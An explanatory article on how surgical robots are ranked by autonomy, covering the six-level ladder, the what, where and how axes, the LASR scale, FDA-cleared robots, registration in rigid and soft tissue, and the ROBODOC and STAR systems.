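# Levels of autonomy for surgical robots: what is automated, where in the body, and how

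## Surgical robots, autonomy and the three questions

A surgical robot is a computer-controlled machine that holds, guides or moves instruments during an operation on a patient. Surgeons and engineers usually rank these robots by autonomy, using a six-level scale that Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Medical robotics*. The scale runs from level 0, where the robot copies the surgeon's hand, to level 5, where it would operate alone. Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control*, suggested refining the scale with three questions: what the robot does by itself, where in the body it does it, and how it is able to do it. They suggested this for an ethical reason, which is that two robots at the same level can require very different supervision from the surgeon, and the level number does not show the difference.

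Surgeons used robots long before anyone ranked the machines by autonomy. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, a review by Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026; a different Yang from the one who proposed the autonomy ladder), says the first robotic operations were brain biopsies in 1985. It also cites a count in which the robotic share of general surgery rose from 1.8% in 2012 to 15.1% in 2018.

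### Teleoperation

*Autonomy in Surgical Robotics* (Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues) places most commercial surgical robots at level 0, meaning they do nothing by themselves. The best known is the da Vinci, a robot for keyhole surgery. Its maker, Intuitive (2026), counted 11,710 installed systems at the end of June 2026, 12% more than a year earlier.

The da Vinci works by teleoperation, meaning that its instruments reproduce the movements of a surgeon at a console. *Robotic invasion of operation theatre and associated anaesthetic issues* (2011) describes the procedure. The surgeon makes three or four small cuts in the patient. A rod with two cameras goes through one cut, and the instruments go through the others. At the console, each of the surgeon's eyes sees the picture from a different camera, which gives a sense of depth, and the surgeon's hands rest on controls rather like joysticks.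 When a control moves, a computer signals the matching instrument, which moves in step with the hand.

Some surgical machines regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cut by themselves, and the questions about autonomy begin with them. The FDA's *Product Classification* has an entry for orthopaedic systems that plan surgical movements before the operation and then execute them "under user supervision". *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, the FDA's guide for patients and doctors, says that a device of this type "is not actually a robot", because it cannot perform surgery without direct human control. That description does not fit the orthopaedic systems, but Ficuciello and colleagues have a similar worry that the phrase "robotic surgery" suggests the machine carries out some part of the operation on its own.

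In teleoperation, the computer can alter the surgeon's hand movement before passing it to the instrument. The simplest alteration is motion scaling. At a ratio of *k* to 1, a hand movement of length *d* becomes an instrument movement of length *d*/*k*. According to the 2011 account, the da Vinci's maximum is 5 to 1, which turns a centimetre of hand movement into two millimetres at the tip. Operations on very small vessels need higher ratios. *Robot-Assisted Lymph Node-to-Vein Anastomosis* (2025), which reports a team's first 22 robotic operations to join lymph nodes to veins, recommends 10 to 1 for vessels narrower than half a millimetre and 7 to 1 for larger ones. Higher ratios give more precision but require the surgeon to make larger movements. At 7 to 1 the surgeon can move only the fingers and hand and rest the forearm on a support, while at 10 to 1 the elbow has to move as well.

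Scaling also shrinks the tremor that every healthy hand has. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Microsurgery Robots*, put that tremor at about 182 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), and the small retinal veins that surgeons would like to inject are typically less than 200 micrometres across. An unaided hand shakes by nearly the width of the vein. Scaling of 10 to 1 would reduce this to about 18 micrometres. But it would reduce the surgeon's intended movements by the same ratio, so scaling cannot separate them from the tremor.

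A tremor filter can partly separate tremor from deliberate hand movement because deliberate movement is slower. *An Incremental Broad-Learning-System-Based Approach for Tremor Attenuation for Robot Tele-Operation* (2023) gives a smaller figure for the size of the tremor, 50 to 100 micrometres along each axis, and places most of it between 8 and 12 oscillations a second. A low-pass filter, which lets slow variation through and blocks fast variation, will remove much of the shake and keep most of the gesture. The da Vinci described in the 2011 account has its cutoff at 6 oscillations a second. Such a filter has no information about the anatomy or what the surgeon is trying to do, so it would remove a deliberate movement just as readily if a surgeon could make one that fast.

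For Ficuciello and colleagues, scaling and filtering leave a robot at level 0 because they only bring the result closer to what the surgeon meant. Surgeons praise other features more often. *Time-series and thematic analyses of clinical utilities and operational issues* (2026) reviews 19 early clinical studies of the da Vinci. Scaling and filtering are among the reported benefits in 7 of them, compared with 12 for the view in depth and 16 for the agility of the instruments in tight spaces.

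### What autonomy means in a machine

In law and philosophy, autonomy usually belongs to persons. An autonomous person is aware of herself and the world around her, and acts on her own intentions. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems*, call this personal autonomy and set it aside because nobody can make an educated guess about whether a machine will ever have it. A robot can, however, have operational autonomy, which is the capacity to carry out a given task, once activated, without further human intervention. This does not imply consciousness or free will. A thermostat that switches a boiler on and off has operational autonomy, and so does a robot that performs part of an operation by itself.

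The definition ties autonomy to a task. A robot can sew a wound by itself and still depend entirely on a surgeon to decide whether the wound needs sewing, so a claim that a robot is autonomous is incomplete unless it specifies the task. A system can also meet the definition without being intelligent, as the thermostat does.

Attanasio and colleagues call a machine "automatic" if it adapts to its surroundings only by making small adjustments to its control settings. Such a machine behaves predictably, but it fails when conditions change too much. They reserve "autonomous" for a machine that can handle a large change by replanning its task, which requires wider knowledge of the field it works in. By this standard, a robot that repeats a stored cutting path is only automatic, although the operational definition counts it as autonomous at cutting because nobody has to steer it.

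Both usages are reasonable, but they serve different needs. An engineer choosing a control method wants to know whether the machine can replan. A surgeon responsible for the patient has to supervise any machine that cuts without her hand on it, whether it replans or merely repeats, so the operational sense is the better starting point for her. In that sense, automatic repetition is the simplest form of autonomy. Whether the machine can also replan affects how closely she must watch it.

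### The six levels

The ladder itself came out of a meeting in Washington in February 2016. The twelve people who signed the resulting editorial in the journal *Science Robotics* were mostly engineers and doctors, with a White House fellow and a science fiction writer among them. Cars already had an official scale of driving automation and medical robots had nothing comparable, so Yang and colleagues offered six levels as "one possible framework" to get a discussion going. They meant it for medical robots of every kind, artificial legs included. For surgery the levels come to this:

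| Level | Name | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | The robot follows the surgeon's commands. | Instruments copy the surgeon's hands on a smaller scale. |
| 1 | Robot assistance | The surgeon steers throughout, and the robot guides or restrains the movement. | A virtual fixture, which is a boundary set in software, resists the surgeon's hand near a nerve. |
| 2 | Task autonomy | The robot carries out a task that the surgeon has chosen and started. | The surgeon marks where a row of stitches should go, and the robot sews it. |
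| 3 | Conditional autonomy | The robot works out a strategy, and the surgeon selects or approves it. | The robot proposes several ways to space the stitches, and the surgeon picks one. |
| 4 | High autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision. | A robotic trainee operates while a senior surgeon supervises. |
| 5 | Full autonomy | The robot needs no human. | A robotic surgeon performs every procedure that a general surgeon can. |

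The sharpest break is between levels 1 and 2, where the surgeon's control changes from continuous to discrete. From level 2 on, the surgeon starts the task, watches it and can stop it, but does not steer it all the way through. At level 3, the robot also takes over some of the planning.

The definitions of the higher levels are less settled. Yang and colleagues define level 4 by the making of medical decisions, whereas Amoroso and Tamburrini define it by the performance of an entire procedure. A robot could do either without the other. Level 3 is defined even more loosely. In the original text, a surgical robot at this level can perform a task "without close oversight", and the only worked example is a powered leg that senses its wearer's wish to move. Ficuciello and colleagues paraphrase the same level as the generation of strategies "under human supervision". The literature on level 3 can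 therefore support two quite different roles for the surgeon, who might approve a plan and then look away, or approve it and keep watching.

Even so, the ladder has become the common reference. Sungyun Yang, Kang and colleagues still use it to define autonomy in surgery in their 2026 review. They report that several commercial systems work at the lower levels and that no robot has reached level 5, which the 2017 editorial called science fiction.

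Yang and colleagues also stressed that at every level from 1 to 4 the patient's doctor keeps a "significant" degree of control. The robot essentially does what the physician commands, and the levels differ in how much of the detail the physician leaves to it. This statement about control matters a good deal for the ethics. In context, it describes surgical robots, but Ficuciello and colleagues treat it as a "key requirement" for every level short of full autonomy, and Amoroso and Tamburrini also call it a requirement.

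The change from description to rule is easy to miss. If the statement is a description, a robot that left the physician with little control would be a counterexample, and someone would have to amend the ladder. If it is a rule, there is something wrong with using that robot. The rule needs an argument to support it. Ficuciello and colleagues argue that robots have no duties and nobody can sensibly blame or punish them, so the duty to prevent harm has to rest with people, who can fulfil it only if they can oversee the machine. This is a fairly strong reason for human control, but it does not settle how much control is "significant", and the original editorial gives no measure. Ficuciello and colleagues call their standard meaningful human control, which is control by a person who has the time, information, competence and authority to judge and change what the machine does.

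### Three questions for robots on the same level

The editorial also contains an early form of the 2019 scheme. Yang and colleagues observed that medical robots, unlike driverless cars, face a "practically limitless" spectrum of tasks, environments, technology and risk, and that level 3 might mean different things for a robot that helps in the home and one that performs surgery. They called for general categories in these areas as a first step. Tasks, environments and technology correspond closely to the 2019 questions of what, where and how, but risk did not get its own question.

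A level might need refining because robots within it can differ in how hard they are to supervise. A robot that mills a cavity in the thigh bone for an artificial hip and a robot that sutures bowel are both level 2, since in each case a surgeon starts the task, watches and can step in. Bone is rigid and a scan predicts its shape well, but bowel deforms and shifts with breathing and blood flow. The surgeon supervising the suturing robot therefore has more to watch for and must also judge whether the robot is adapting properly.

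The three questions give three axes along which to describe a robot:

- The what axis is the function or task that the robot performs by itself.
- The where axis is the bodily environment in which the robot acts, above all how rigid and predictable it is.
- The how axis is the capability that makes the autonomous action possible, such as a fixed plan, sensor feedback or learning.

Ficuciello and colleagues see the levels of autonomy as already based chiefly on what the robot does by itself. They add two axes, where in the body the robot works and how the task is automated, which distinguish robots at the same level. The milling and suturing robots differ on the where axis. Two robots that enforce the same kind of boundary around a nerve may differ on the how axis, if a surgeon drew one boundary and machine learning derived the other from data.

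Fanny Ficuciello, Guglielmo Tamburrini, Luigi Villani and Bruno Siciliano work in electrical engineering and information technology at the University of Naples Federico II, and their co-author Alberto Arezzo works in surgical sciences at Turin. They arrived at the three axes by looking at the ways autonomy varied among existing machines for keyhole surgery. They introduce the axes with a "roughly speaking" and do not argue that the list is complete. They also limited themselves to levels 0 to 3, because they expected ethical analysis of levels 4 and 5 to stay "purely speculative" for some time. The scheme is therefore best taken as a working tool for robots that exist or soon will, and its value depends on whether its distinctions matter to the person supervising the robot.

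Amoroso, of the University of Cagliari, and Tamburrini restated it in 2021 in a chapter mainly about judges' use of artificial intelligence, with surgical robots as a case study in human responsibility. They write that anyone choosing the right form of control over these robots has to consider the functions that define the robot's task, the bodily environments in which it operates, and the capabilities, such as learning, that it uses to perform the task. The wording is slightly more exact than in 2019, but the content is the same.

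The chapter also applies the three questions outside medicine, to autonomous weapons. "What" covers whether a mission is defensive or offensive and whether its targets are people or equipment. "Where" covers the time and area of the attack and how predictable the surroundings are, and "how" covers the weapon's powers of perception and cognition. The fact that these headings fit both a missile battery and a suturing robot suggests that they are general, but they may equally be so broad that they fit almost any machine. In that case, the useful content is in what each field puts under them. For surgery, a good example is the rigidity of the tissue, which has no obvious counterpart in the other fields.

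The most recent statement, *Meaningful human control of increasingly autonomous robots for surgery* (Ficuciello, Hamedani and Tamburrini, 2024), sets out the surgeon's duties of control for each level of autonomy. These duties then vary with the action, the environment where it takes place, and the robotic skills and technologies behind it. The 2019 paper had already treated microsurgery as the main driver of greater autonomy, and the 2024 paper adds emergency surgery as a second.

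## What is automated: from steadying a hand to running a whole operation

The what axis is the function or task that a robot performs by itself, and a single operation includes many candidates. To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon holds the organ up, clears the tissue around its duct and artery, clips and cuts both, and frees the organ from the liver. A robot could take over any one of these tasks and leave the rest to the surgeon. It could also take over work that involves no movement, such as planning before the operation. Ficuciello and colleagues list such planning as something a robot can do autonomously, along with performing a task under supervision and working out where a virtual fixture should restrain an instrument.

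### Procedures, tasks and motions

*Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (Yip and Das, 2017) compares surgery to language because both break down into smaller and smaller parts. A procedure consists of tasks, such as suturing or cutting out tissue, and each task consists of basic motions that researchers call surgemes. Adding steps between the procedure and the task is also useful. For example, dividing the duct is a step of gallbladder removal that involves the tasks of dissecting, clipping and cutting.

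A robot described as autonomous may automate only part of a task. To suture, a robot has to drive the needle through the tissue, catch it on the far side, and then tie a knot. Attanasio and colleagues found plenty of research on needle driving and on knot tying, but little that combined them on a commercial robot. One system they reviewed drove the needle with a success rate of 87%. Another tied two kinds of knot in about ten seconds, which is comparable to a person. A paper on either system could have "autonomous suturing" in its title, even though a surgeon would still have to do the other step.

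The automated task is often even smaller. Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, report that peg transfer, in which a trainee moves small objects from one peg to another, is the training exercise researchers automate most. They suspect researchers choose it because it is simple. The longer-term aim is to have the robot do the slow, monotonous parts of an operation so that the surgeon can concentrate on the critical ones.

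Some groups have moved on to real surgical tasks. A team at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) tested an AI system on the Sentire surgical robot in a live animal, where it autonomously held tissue out of the way, picked up gauze and clipped blood vessels. Doing these three tasks by itself doesn't necessarily make the system autonomous at an operation that includes them, because someone still has to decide which vessel to clip and when.

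### Four functions within a task

Even within one task, the surgeon and the robot can divide the work in different ways. In May 2017 the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, published a vocabulary for this. IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2017), a technical report with the number IEC/TR 60601-4-1, is guidance for manufacturers on managing the risks of medical machines that have some autonomy. It distinguishes four functions:

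- Generate: work out the possible courses of action, or options.
- Select: choose one of them.
- Execute: carry it out.
- Monitor: keep track of the patient, the instruments and how the action is going.

A surgeon closing a cut with a row of stitches might sew by teleoperation, mark a line for the robot to sew along, or let the robot propose where the stitches should go.

| Function | Surgeon sews by teleoperation | Surgeon marks the line | Robot proposes the stitches |
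|---|---|---|---|
| Generate | Surgeon | Surgeon | Robot offers several spacings |
| Select | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon picks one |
| Execute | Surgeon, through the robot | Robot | Robot |
| Monitor | Surgeon | Surgeon watches; robot limits the tension on the thread | Surgeon watches; robot updates its plan as the tissue moves |

On the 2017 ladder, these three arrangements are at levels 0, 2 and 3. Real robots fit the columns less neatly. With the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), a research machine that sews bowel, the surgeon specifies every point where the needle enters in manual mode, but only draws the outline in automatic mode and leaves the software to work out the points. Attanasio and colleagues put both modes at level 2 because the surgeon defines the outline, even though the robot generates the needle points in automatic mode. Ficuciello and colleagues also put STAR at level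 2, yet they describe software that computes an optimised plan and adjusts it as the tissue deforms, which is very close to what Attanasio and colleagues require for level 3.

An "option" can be large or small, so anyone filling in a table like the one above must first decide what size of option to count. With STAR, the surgeon generates the line and the robot generates the points along it. *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery* (Wang, Bai and Ren, 2026) addresses the difference in size explicitly in its design for an AI assistant at levels 2 to 3. The surgeon chooses the task, such as pulling a flap of tissue taut. The system works out how each instrument should move, chooses among small variations within limits approved in advance, and carries out the movement while the surgeon can override it. Selection therefore belongs to the surgeon for tasks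 and partly to the system for motions.

A single ladder also inevitably loses information about who performs each of the four functions. If each function belongs wholly to the surgeon or wholly to the robot, there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to divide a task, and the ladder has to put them all in one order. Some have no natural order. For example, one robot might plan a needle's path and leave the surgeon to insert the needle, while another cuts along a path the surgeon has planned. Each robot has taken over one function, so counting functions cannot show which is more autonomous. The IEC report includes three example methods for classifying a machine's overall degree of autonomy: descriptive, binary and weighted. A weighted score could rank the two robots, but only after someone has decided how much planning counts relative to cutting.

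### Rival ladders

Yip and Das sort surgical robots into four modes. Under direct control, the robot only carries out the surgeon's commands, as the da Vinci does. Under shared control, the surgeon and robot move the same instrument together. With the Steady Hand robot for eye surgery, their example, the surgeon moves the instrument and the robot resists in proportion to the force at the instrument's tip. Under supervised autonomy, the robot makes the movements while the surgeon gives high-level commands and watches. A fully autonomous robot would replace the surgeon during the operation, but Yip and Das knew of no example.

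These modes are easy to apply because they depend on what the surgeon's hands are doing. They are less informative about planning, since a robot that follows the surgeon's plan and one that draws up its own can both count as supervised. Yip and Das accept that one machine can work in several modes, and they list EndoBot, a robot for keyhole surgery, under direct, shared and supervised control.

They also describe the da Vinci as technically capable of autonomous movement, although it was not approved for this when they wrote. The "what" axis has to record what a robot does in use, because rating the da Vinci by what its motors and software could do would put it much higher.

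Attanasio and colleagues keep the six levels but distinguish level 2 from level 3 more sharply by who supplies the details of the task. The surgeon provides all of them at level 2, while at level 3 the robot extracts them from images and other data and revises the plan as it works. They also widen level 1 to include systems that only provide information, for instance by overlaying the position of a tumour on the camera picture.

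One example is a robot that guides an endoscope through the bowel with a magnet outside the body. The doctor normally steers it at level 1, while software limits its movement. Looking backwards requires a bend that is very hard to work out by hand, so an algorithm takes over the magnet and the robot operates at level 2 until the bend is complete. The robot's level therefore depends on what it is doing at that point in the procedure.

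*Autonomy for Surgical Robots* (Haidegger, 2019) introduced another six-level scale, on which level 3 is "supervised autonomy" instead of "conditional autonomy". A robot at this level completes large sections of an operation and makes minor decisions while a person supervises all of it. This settles how closely the surgeon watches at level 3, which the original scale left unclear. Nagy and Haidegger explain that at level 2 the surgeon has to notice and fix whatever goes wrong, but from level 3 up the robot must recognise unexpected events and either deal with them or ask the surgeon to take over. The robot's reaction time therefore starts to matter at level 3.

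The most detailed revision is the Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics (LASR) scale, which Lee, Baker and colleagues built from the earlier scales and surgeons' feedback in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (2024). LASR reserves level 0 for surgery without a robot, so every surgical robot starts at level 1. It also changes where level 4 begins. Under the 2017 wording, which SurgRob's *Autonomy for surgical robots* (2017) reproduces, the human at level 3 can "approve an autonomously selected strategy". LASR places a robot that picks the best plan itself and then asks for approval at level 4, and uses level 3 for robots that offer strategies for the surgeon to choose from or revise.

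Researchers have placed robots that mill bone for an artificial joint at levels 2, 3 and 4, although they largely agree that the surgeon approves a plan, the robot cuts and the surgeon watches. Ficuciello and colleagues put ROBODOC, an early robot of this kind, at level 2. Lee and colleagues put the TSolution One, from the company that sold ROBODOC, at level 3, because its software designs a plan for the individual patient. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, call autonomous bone milling "a level-4 action on tissue". They classify by whether the machine or the hand changes the tissue, so they also place laser eye surgery at level 4 and describe the heart pacemaker as effectively level 5. Their examples are a useful reminder that doctors have trusted autonomous devices for years, but their approach makes level 4 very broad, because it groups a laser that follows a programmed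 sequence with a robot that makes medical decisions.

### The robots that the FDA had cleared by 2023

Lee and colleagues built LASR to count how many surgical robots are at each level of autonomy. They searched three FDA databases for surgical robots that the agency had cleared since the start of 2015, including new versions of older machines. They screened 37,981 records, read 6,445 reports and found 49 distinct robots. Of these, 42 (86%) were at level 1, four (8%) at level 2 and three (6%) at level 3, the highest level any robot reached.

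| Robot | LASR level | What it does by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Senhance (Asensus Surgical) | 2 | Moves the camera in keyhole surgery and identifies anatomical structures in the picture |
| CorPath GRX (Corindus) | 2 | Makes preset movements that help a doctor steer instruments through blood vessels |
| AquaBeam (Procept BioRobotics) | 2 | Removes prostate tissue with a water jet, following a treatment map |
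| TMINI (Think Surgical) | 2 | Compensates for movements of the surgeon's hand as she holds the tool in knee surgery |
| Mona Lisa 2.0 (Biobot) | 3 | Proposes a plan for a prostate biopsy and positions the needle guide |
| TSolution One (Think Surgical) | 3 | Plans the preparation of bone for a knee or hip implant and mills the bone |
| ARTAS iX (Venus Concept) | 3 | Maps hair follicles, lines itself up with each one and harvests it for transplant |

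LASR grades a robot by its most autonomous function, so level 2 is a mixed group. The Senhance is at level 2 largely because of its camera control, while the surgeon still moves the instruments. With the TMINI, the surgeon holds the tool throughout, which looks more like the continuous control of level 1 on the 2017 ladder. The CorPath's automatic movements include turning a guidewire as the doctor pulls it back, which Attanasio and colleagues treat as level 1 assistance. Of the four level 2 robots, only the AquaBeam removes tissue by itself, and it is the one a surgeon would have to supervise in the way the ladder suggests.

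Of the three level 3 robots, the Mona Lisa and the ARTAS first received clearance in 2011, and the TSolution One in 2015. Lee and colleagues see a gradual shift towards automation since 2017, but their evidence is three new level 2 robots. They also found clinical test data for all three level 3 robots, but for only 13 of the 42 level 1 robots.

The 86% is a share of robot models, so a machine in thousands of hospitals counts the same as one that few surgeons have used. One researcher did the screening and relied partly on manufacturers' websites, where automation is a selling point. The review also left out robots that deliver radiation or focused ultrasound because they need no incision, though some of them are highly automated.

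*Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* (Jorba‐Garcia, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists ten robots for placing dental implants, four at level 1 and six at level 2. Two of the level 2 robots are research systems, and one of the level 1 robots is not due until 2027. Yomi, the only robot on the list with FDA clearance, is at level 1. The four level 2 robots that are not research systems are all approved in China, and one is also approved in Europe. A count of FDA clearances therefore misses much of the task autonomy available to dentists elsewhere.

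### Robots that are hard to place

Teleoperated robots are the most common source of confusion. The 2017 ladder puts them at level 0, as do Attanasio and colleagues and Ficuciello and colleagues. Lee and colleagues and Gumbs and colleagues put them at level 1. Yet Lee and colleagues write that at level 1 the surgeon generates, selects, executes and monitors every action, which is what the first three sources mean by level 0. Lee and colleagues count the robot's help with execution, such as filtering out tremor, toward its level, and Ficuciello and colleagues do not.

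The surgeon performs all four functions whether these robots are classed as level 0 or level 1, so the dispute is only about the label. The difference in labels can still mislead. "Most commercial robots are at level 0" and "86% of cleared robots are at level 1" describe largely the same machines, but they sound like conflicting findings or like progress between two dates.

Robots that plan are harder to classify. The CyberKnife treats tumours with beams of radiation from many angles. As Yip and Das describe it, the surgeon outlines the tumour and the regions around it on a scan, software computes a plan for the beams, and the surgeon adjusts the plan. The robot then delivers the dose and updates the target's position as the patient breathes. This fits level 3 as Attanasio and colleagues define it, because the system generates the plan, carries it out and does much of the monitoring, while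 the surgeon has the final say over the plan and supervises the treatment. Yet they include a picture of the CyberKnife among the commercial platforms in their account of level 0. Gumbs and colleagues describe the same kind of treatment as autonomous and group it with their level 4 examples, and LASR excludes it.

The NeuroMate, a robot for brain surgery, also plans, but it executes much less. Its software locates markers on the patient's head, matches them to a scan and plans a path to the target. The robot then moves into position for a procedure such as implanting a stimulator deep in the brain. Yip and Das class both the NeuroMate and the CyberKnife as supervised, although the CyberKnife delivers the treatment and the NeuroMate only prepares for it. Level 3 on LASR requires a robot to propose a plan and then carry it out, so a robot that plans the whole task but performs only the first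 part does not clearly fit. The Mona Lisa is similarly hard to classify, since positioning a needle guide is only part of taking a biopsy.

Level 2 can be too coarse a category for dental robots, even when the tissue and the plan are the same. Jorba‐Garcia and colleagues divide this level into semi-active and active robots. With a semi-active robot, the surgeon moves the arm into the patient's mouth, and the robot then drills the hole for the implant. An active robot also moves into the mouth by itself, once someone has defined its path in and out. Of the ten robots they list, only the Yakebot is active.

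Both kinds of dental robot drill into the jaw under supervision, so they are on the same level of the 2017 ladder. But the supervisor of an active robot also has to watch an arm carry a drill past the lips, tongue and teeth. This is an intralevel distinction, a difference between robots on the same level that changes what the supervisor must do. Ficuciello and colleagues based their intralevel distinctions on the where and how axes. The dental robots suggest that the what axis needs finer divisions too.

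The humanoid robots of July 2026 are easier to classify than the headlines suggested, because surgeons controlled them. UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* announced two gallbladder removals in pigs, which the university's engineers and surgeons had reported in the journal *Nature*. In one, a humanoid led and a human surgeon assisted, and in the other, two humanoids worked together. The headline of ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) presents the robots as the surgeons, although the article makes clear that human surgeons guided them.

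Because surgeons teleoperated the humanoids, people performed all four functions, which puts the robots at level 0 on the 2017 ladder and level 1 on LASR. This is direct control in the four modes of Yip and Das, and Michael Yip was also one of the researchers who worked on the humanoids. What was new was the robot's body. Ryan Broderick, a surgeon at the university, told ABC News that it fitted into the space where a human assistant normally stands, unlike larger surgical robots. The Hong Kong system that clips a vessel by itself is far more automated than a humanoid that removes a whole gallbladder under a surgeon's control.

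### What a level number tells a reader

Level numbers are most reliable at the border between levels 1 and 2, where the operator's continuous control ends, though careful authors have disagreed even there about the TMINI and the CorPath. At higher levels, a number means little unless the reader knows which scale it comes from. Bone-milling robots, for example, have been placed at levels 2, 3 and 4.

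The number leaves out the task. The Senhance and the AquaBeam have the same level on LASR, but a mistake by a robot that points a camera is usually easier to correct than a mistake by one that removes tissue. The number also doesn't show whether it describes the robot's usual way of working or its most autonomous function, or how the surgeon and the robot share the monitoring.

Some recent authors have responded by splitting the grade into parts. *Advancements and challenges in autonomous endovascular interventional robotics*, a review of robots that work inside blood vessels, proposes a scale that assigns sensing, control and execution separately to the human or the machine at each level. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 review of robots in clinical care, recommends reporting four things so that a single label does not hide differences among them: what the robot can sense, plan or execute;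 what the AI can recommend; how far the work can proceed without continuous input; and who sets the goals, approves risky actions and remains accountable.

For most purposes, a sentence describing what the robot does is enough. For example, the AquaBeam removes prostate tissue by itself, along an outline that the surgeon has drawn on an ultrasound scan, while she watches. This is much more informative to a hospital or a patient than "level 2", but it gives little indication of how hard the task is. According to Nagy and Haidegger, most research on automating surgical subtasks uses simplified silicone models, and a robot that sews silicone by itself would be described in the same way as one that sews living bowel.

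## Where in the body the robot works

The most useful way to compare the sites where surgical robots work is by how predictable they are. A site is predictable to the extent that a surgeon can measure it before the operation, that it stays in place, and that it keeps its shape when an instrument touches it. Living bowel is harder to sew than silicone on a workbench mainly because it is less predictable. Rigidity is only a rough guide to predictability, because hard tissue can move unexpectedly and some soft tissue is fairly predictable.

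### Matching a scan to the patient

A robot that follows a plan drawn on a scan has to find the planned points in the operating theatre. The scan gives positions relative to the scanner, but the robot's arm moves relative to its own base. Registration is the step that converts one set of positions into the other. For a rigid object the conversion is

*q* = *Rp* + *t*

where *p* is a point on the scan, *q* is the same point in the robot's coordinates, *R* is a rotation and *t* is a shift. The rotation takes three numbers and the shift takes three more, so six numbers fix the position of a whole bone. Three landmarks that do not lie on one line are enough to find them. The same six numbers then locate every other point in the bone, including the inside, which nobody can see. If the bone moves, the software only has to find six new numbers.

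The result is never perfect. A one-degree error in rotation moves a point 100 mm from the centre of rotation out of place by about 1.7 mm. But the error has a simple form, and the surgeon can check it by touching a known point on the bone.

In soft tissue, each point can also move by itself:

*q* = *Rp* + *t* + *u*(*p*)

Here *u* is an extra displacement that differs from point to point and changes with each breath, pull and cut, so the positions of three landmarks are little help in locating a fourth point. Nagy and Haidegger (2020) conclude in *Autonomous Surgical Robotics at Task and Subtask Levels* that exact registration is possible on rigid tissue, but that soft tissue moves and deforms too much for a robot to use tool paths computed in advance. The robot has to keep tracking the tissue with cameras as it works, which is difficult inside the body because wet surfaces reflect light and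 different organs look similar.

Looking takes time, and the tissue moves in the meantime. Suppose that breathing carries a piece of tissue 10 mm either way every 4 seconds, so that its position in millimetres is

*x*(*t*) = 10 sin(2π*t*/4)

Its speed peaks at 10 × 2π/4, or about 16 mm a second. If 0.2 seconds pass between when the camera takes a picture and when the needle arrives, the needle can miss by about 3 mm.

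Because breathing is regular, a robot can reduce this error by predicting where the tissue will be, or by acting at the end of a breath, when the tissue almost stops before reversing. A delay of 0.2 seconds from that turning point adds only about half a millimetre of error. Neither method helps much when the bowel suddenly contracts or an assistant's instrument tugs on the tissue.

### ROBODOC and the thigh bone

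ROBODOC shapes the cavity in the thigh bone for the stem of an artificial hip, a job surgeons conventionally do with hand rasps. The review *Orthopedic surgical robotic systems in knee arthroplasty* dates ROBODOC's introduction into patient care to 1992.

In the original version, a surgeon put marker pins into the bone before a CT scan recorded both. The surgeon then chose the implant's size and position on a three-dimensional model, using a planning workstation called ORTHODOC. During the operation, the robot found the pins by touch. *Bone motion tracking system*, a patent, describes how an arm can be registered to the bone by touching each pin in turn and recording its position in the arm's own coordinates. The pins had disadvantages for patients, surgeons and clinics, and users asked for a system that needed only one operation. *ROBODOC achieves pinless registration* describes the replacement,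 DigiMatch, which matches points measured on the bone's surface to the scan.

After registration, the robot mills the cavity according to the stored plan. It also tracks the bone to detect movement. If something unexpected happens, the surgeon has to press the emergency stop. The method depends on the thigh bone having the same shape in theatre as in the scanner.

Shunsaku Nishihara and colleagues in Osaka tested the milling in a randomised trial of 156 hip replacements in 140 patients, with 78 hips in each group. Healio's *Robotic milling may provide better long-term THA results over manual femoral preparation* (2006) reports the trial. (Ficuciello and colleagues give 78 as the total.) Surgeons planned every operation on ORTHODOC and inserted every implant by hand, so the trial compared robotic milling with hand rasping and did not test the benefit of planning from a CT scan.

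Robotic surgery took longer, but patients lost less blood and their implants fitted the bone better on X-ray. Five thigh bones cracked in the rasping group and none in the robotic milling group. The cracks happened as surgeons drove the stem in by hand, as they did in both groups, so the difference was probably because the milled cavities fitted the stems better. Hip scores were similar at three months but significantly better in the robotic group at two years.

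Other trials were less favourable. *A comparison between robotic-assisted and manual implantation of cementless total hip arthroplasty* compared 75 robotic hips with 71 hand-rasped ones and found a slight advantage for the robot at two and three years that was no longer significant at five. In a randomised trial of 154 patients by Honl and colleagues, surgeons had to abandon 18% of the attempted robotic implantations and finish by hand because the system failed, according to *Evidence for robots*. *Comparison of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures Between Robotic-Assisted and Manual Total Hip Arthroplasty* reports that 11 of Honl's robotic patients (18%) later dislocated the new hip, against 3 (4%) in the manual group. Nine robotic patients (15%) needed revision surgery, against two (3%) in the manual group.

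These figures do not show what caused the dislocations. Still, a hip's stability depends on the surrounding muscles as well as the fit of the stem, and a robot has to reach the bone through those muscles. ROBODOC's scan and registration covered only the bone. Bone's rigidity made autonomous cutting practical in the 1990s but did not guarantee a good result for the whole operation.

### STAR and the bowel

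STAR joins two ends of bowel, a procedure called anastomosis. The 2016 version mapped the bowel during the operation because an earlier scan would have been out of date by then.

A near-infrared camera tracked fluorescent markers in the bowel wall while a second camera recorded the whole surgical field in three dimensions. Software fitted the stitching plan to a line through the markers so the plan could follow the tissue. A robotic arm with a motorised sewing tool then placed the stitches, and a force sensor limited the tension between thread and tissue. The surgeon supervised and could correct the position of the tool.

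ROBODOC's pins and STAR's markers both give the robot landmarks that it can find reliably. A few pins locate an entire bone, but a marker in the bowel mainly locates the tissue beside it, and only for a moment. STAR therefore needed continuous tracking, whereas ROBODOC could start after measuring the pins.

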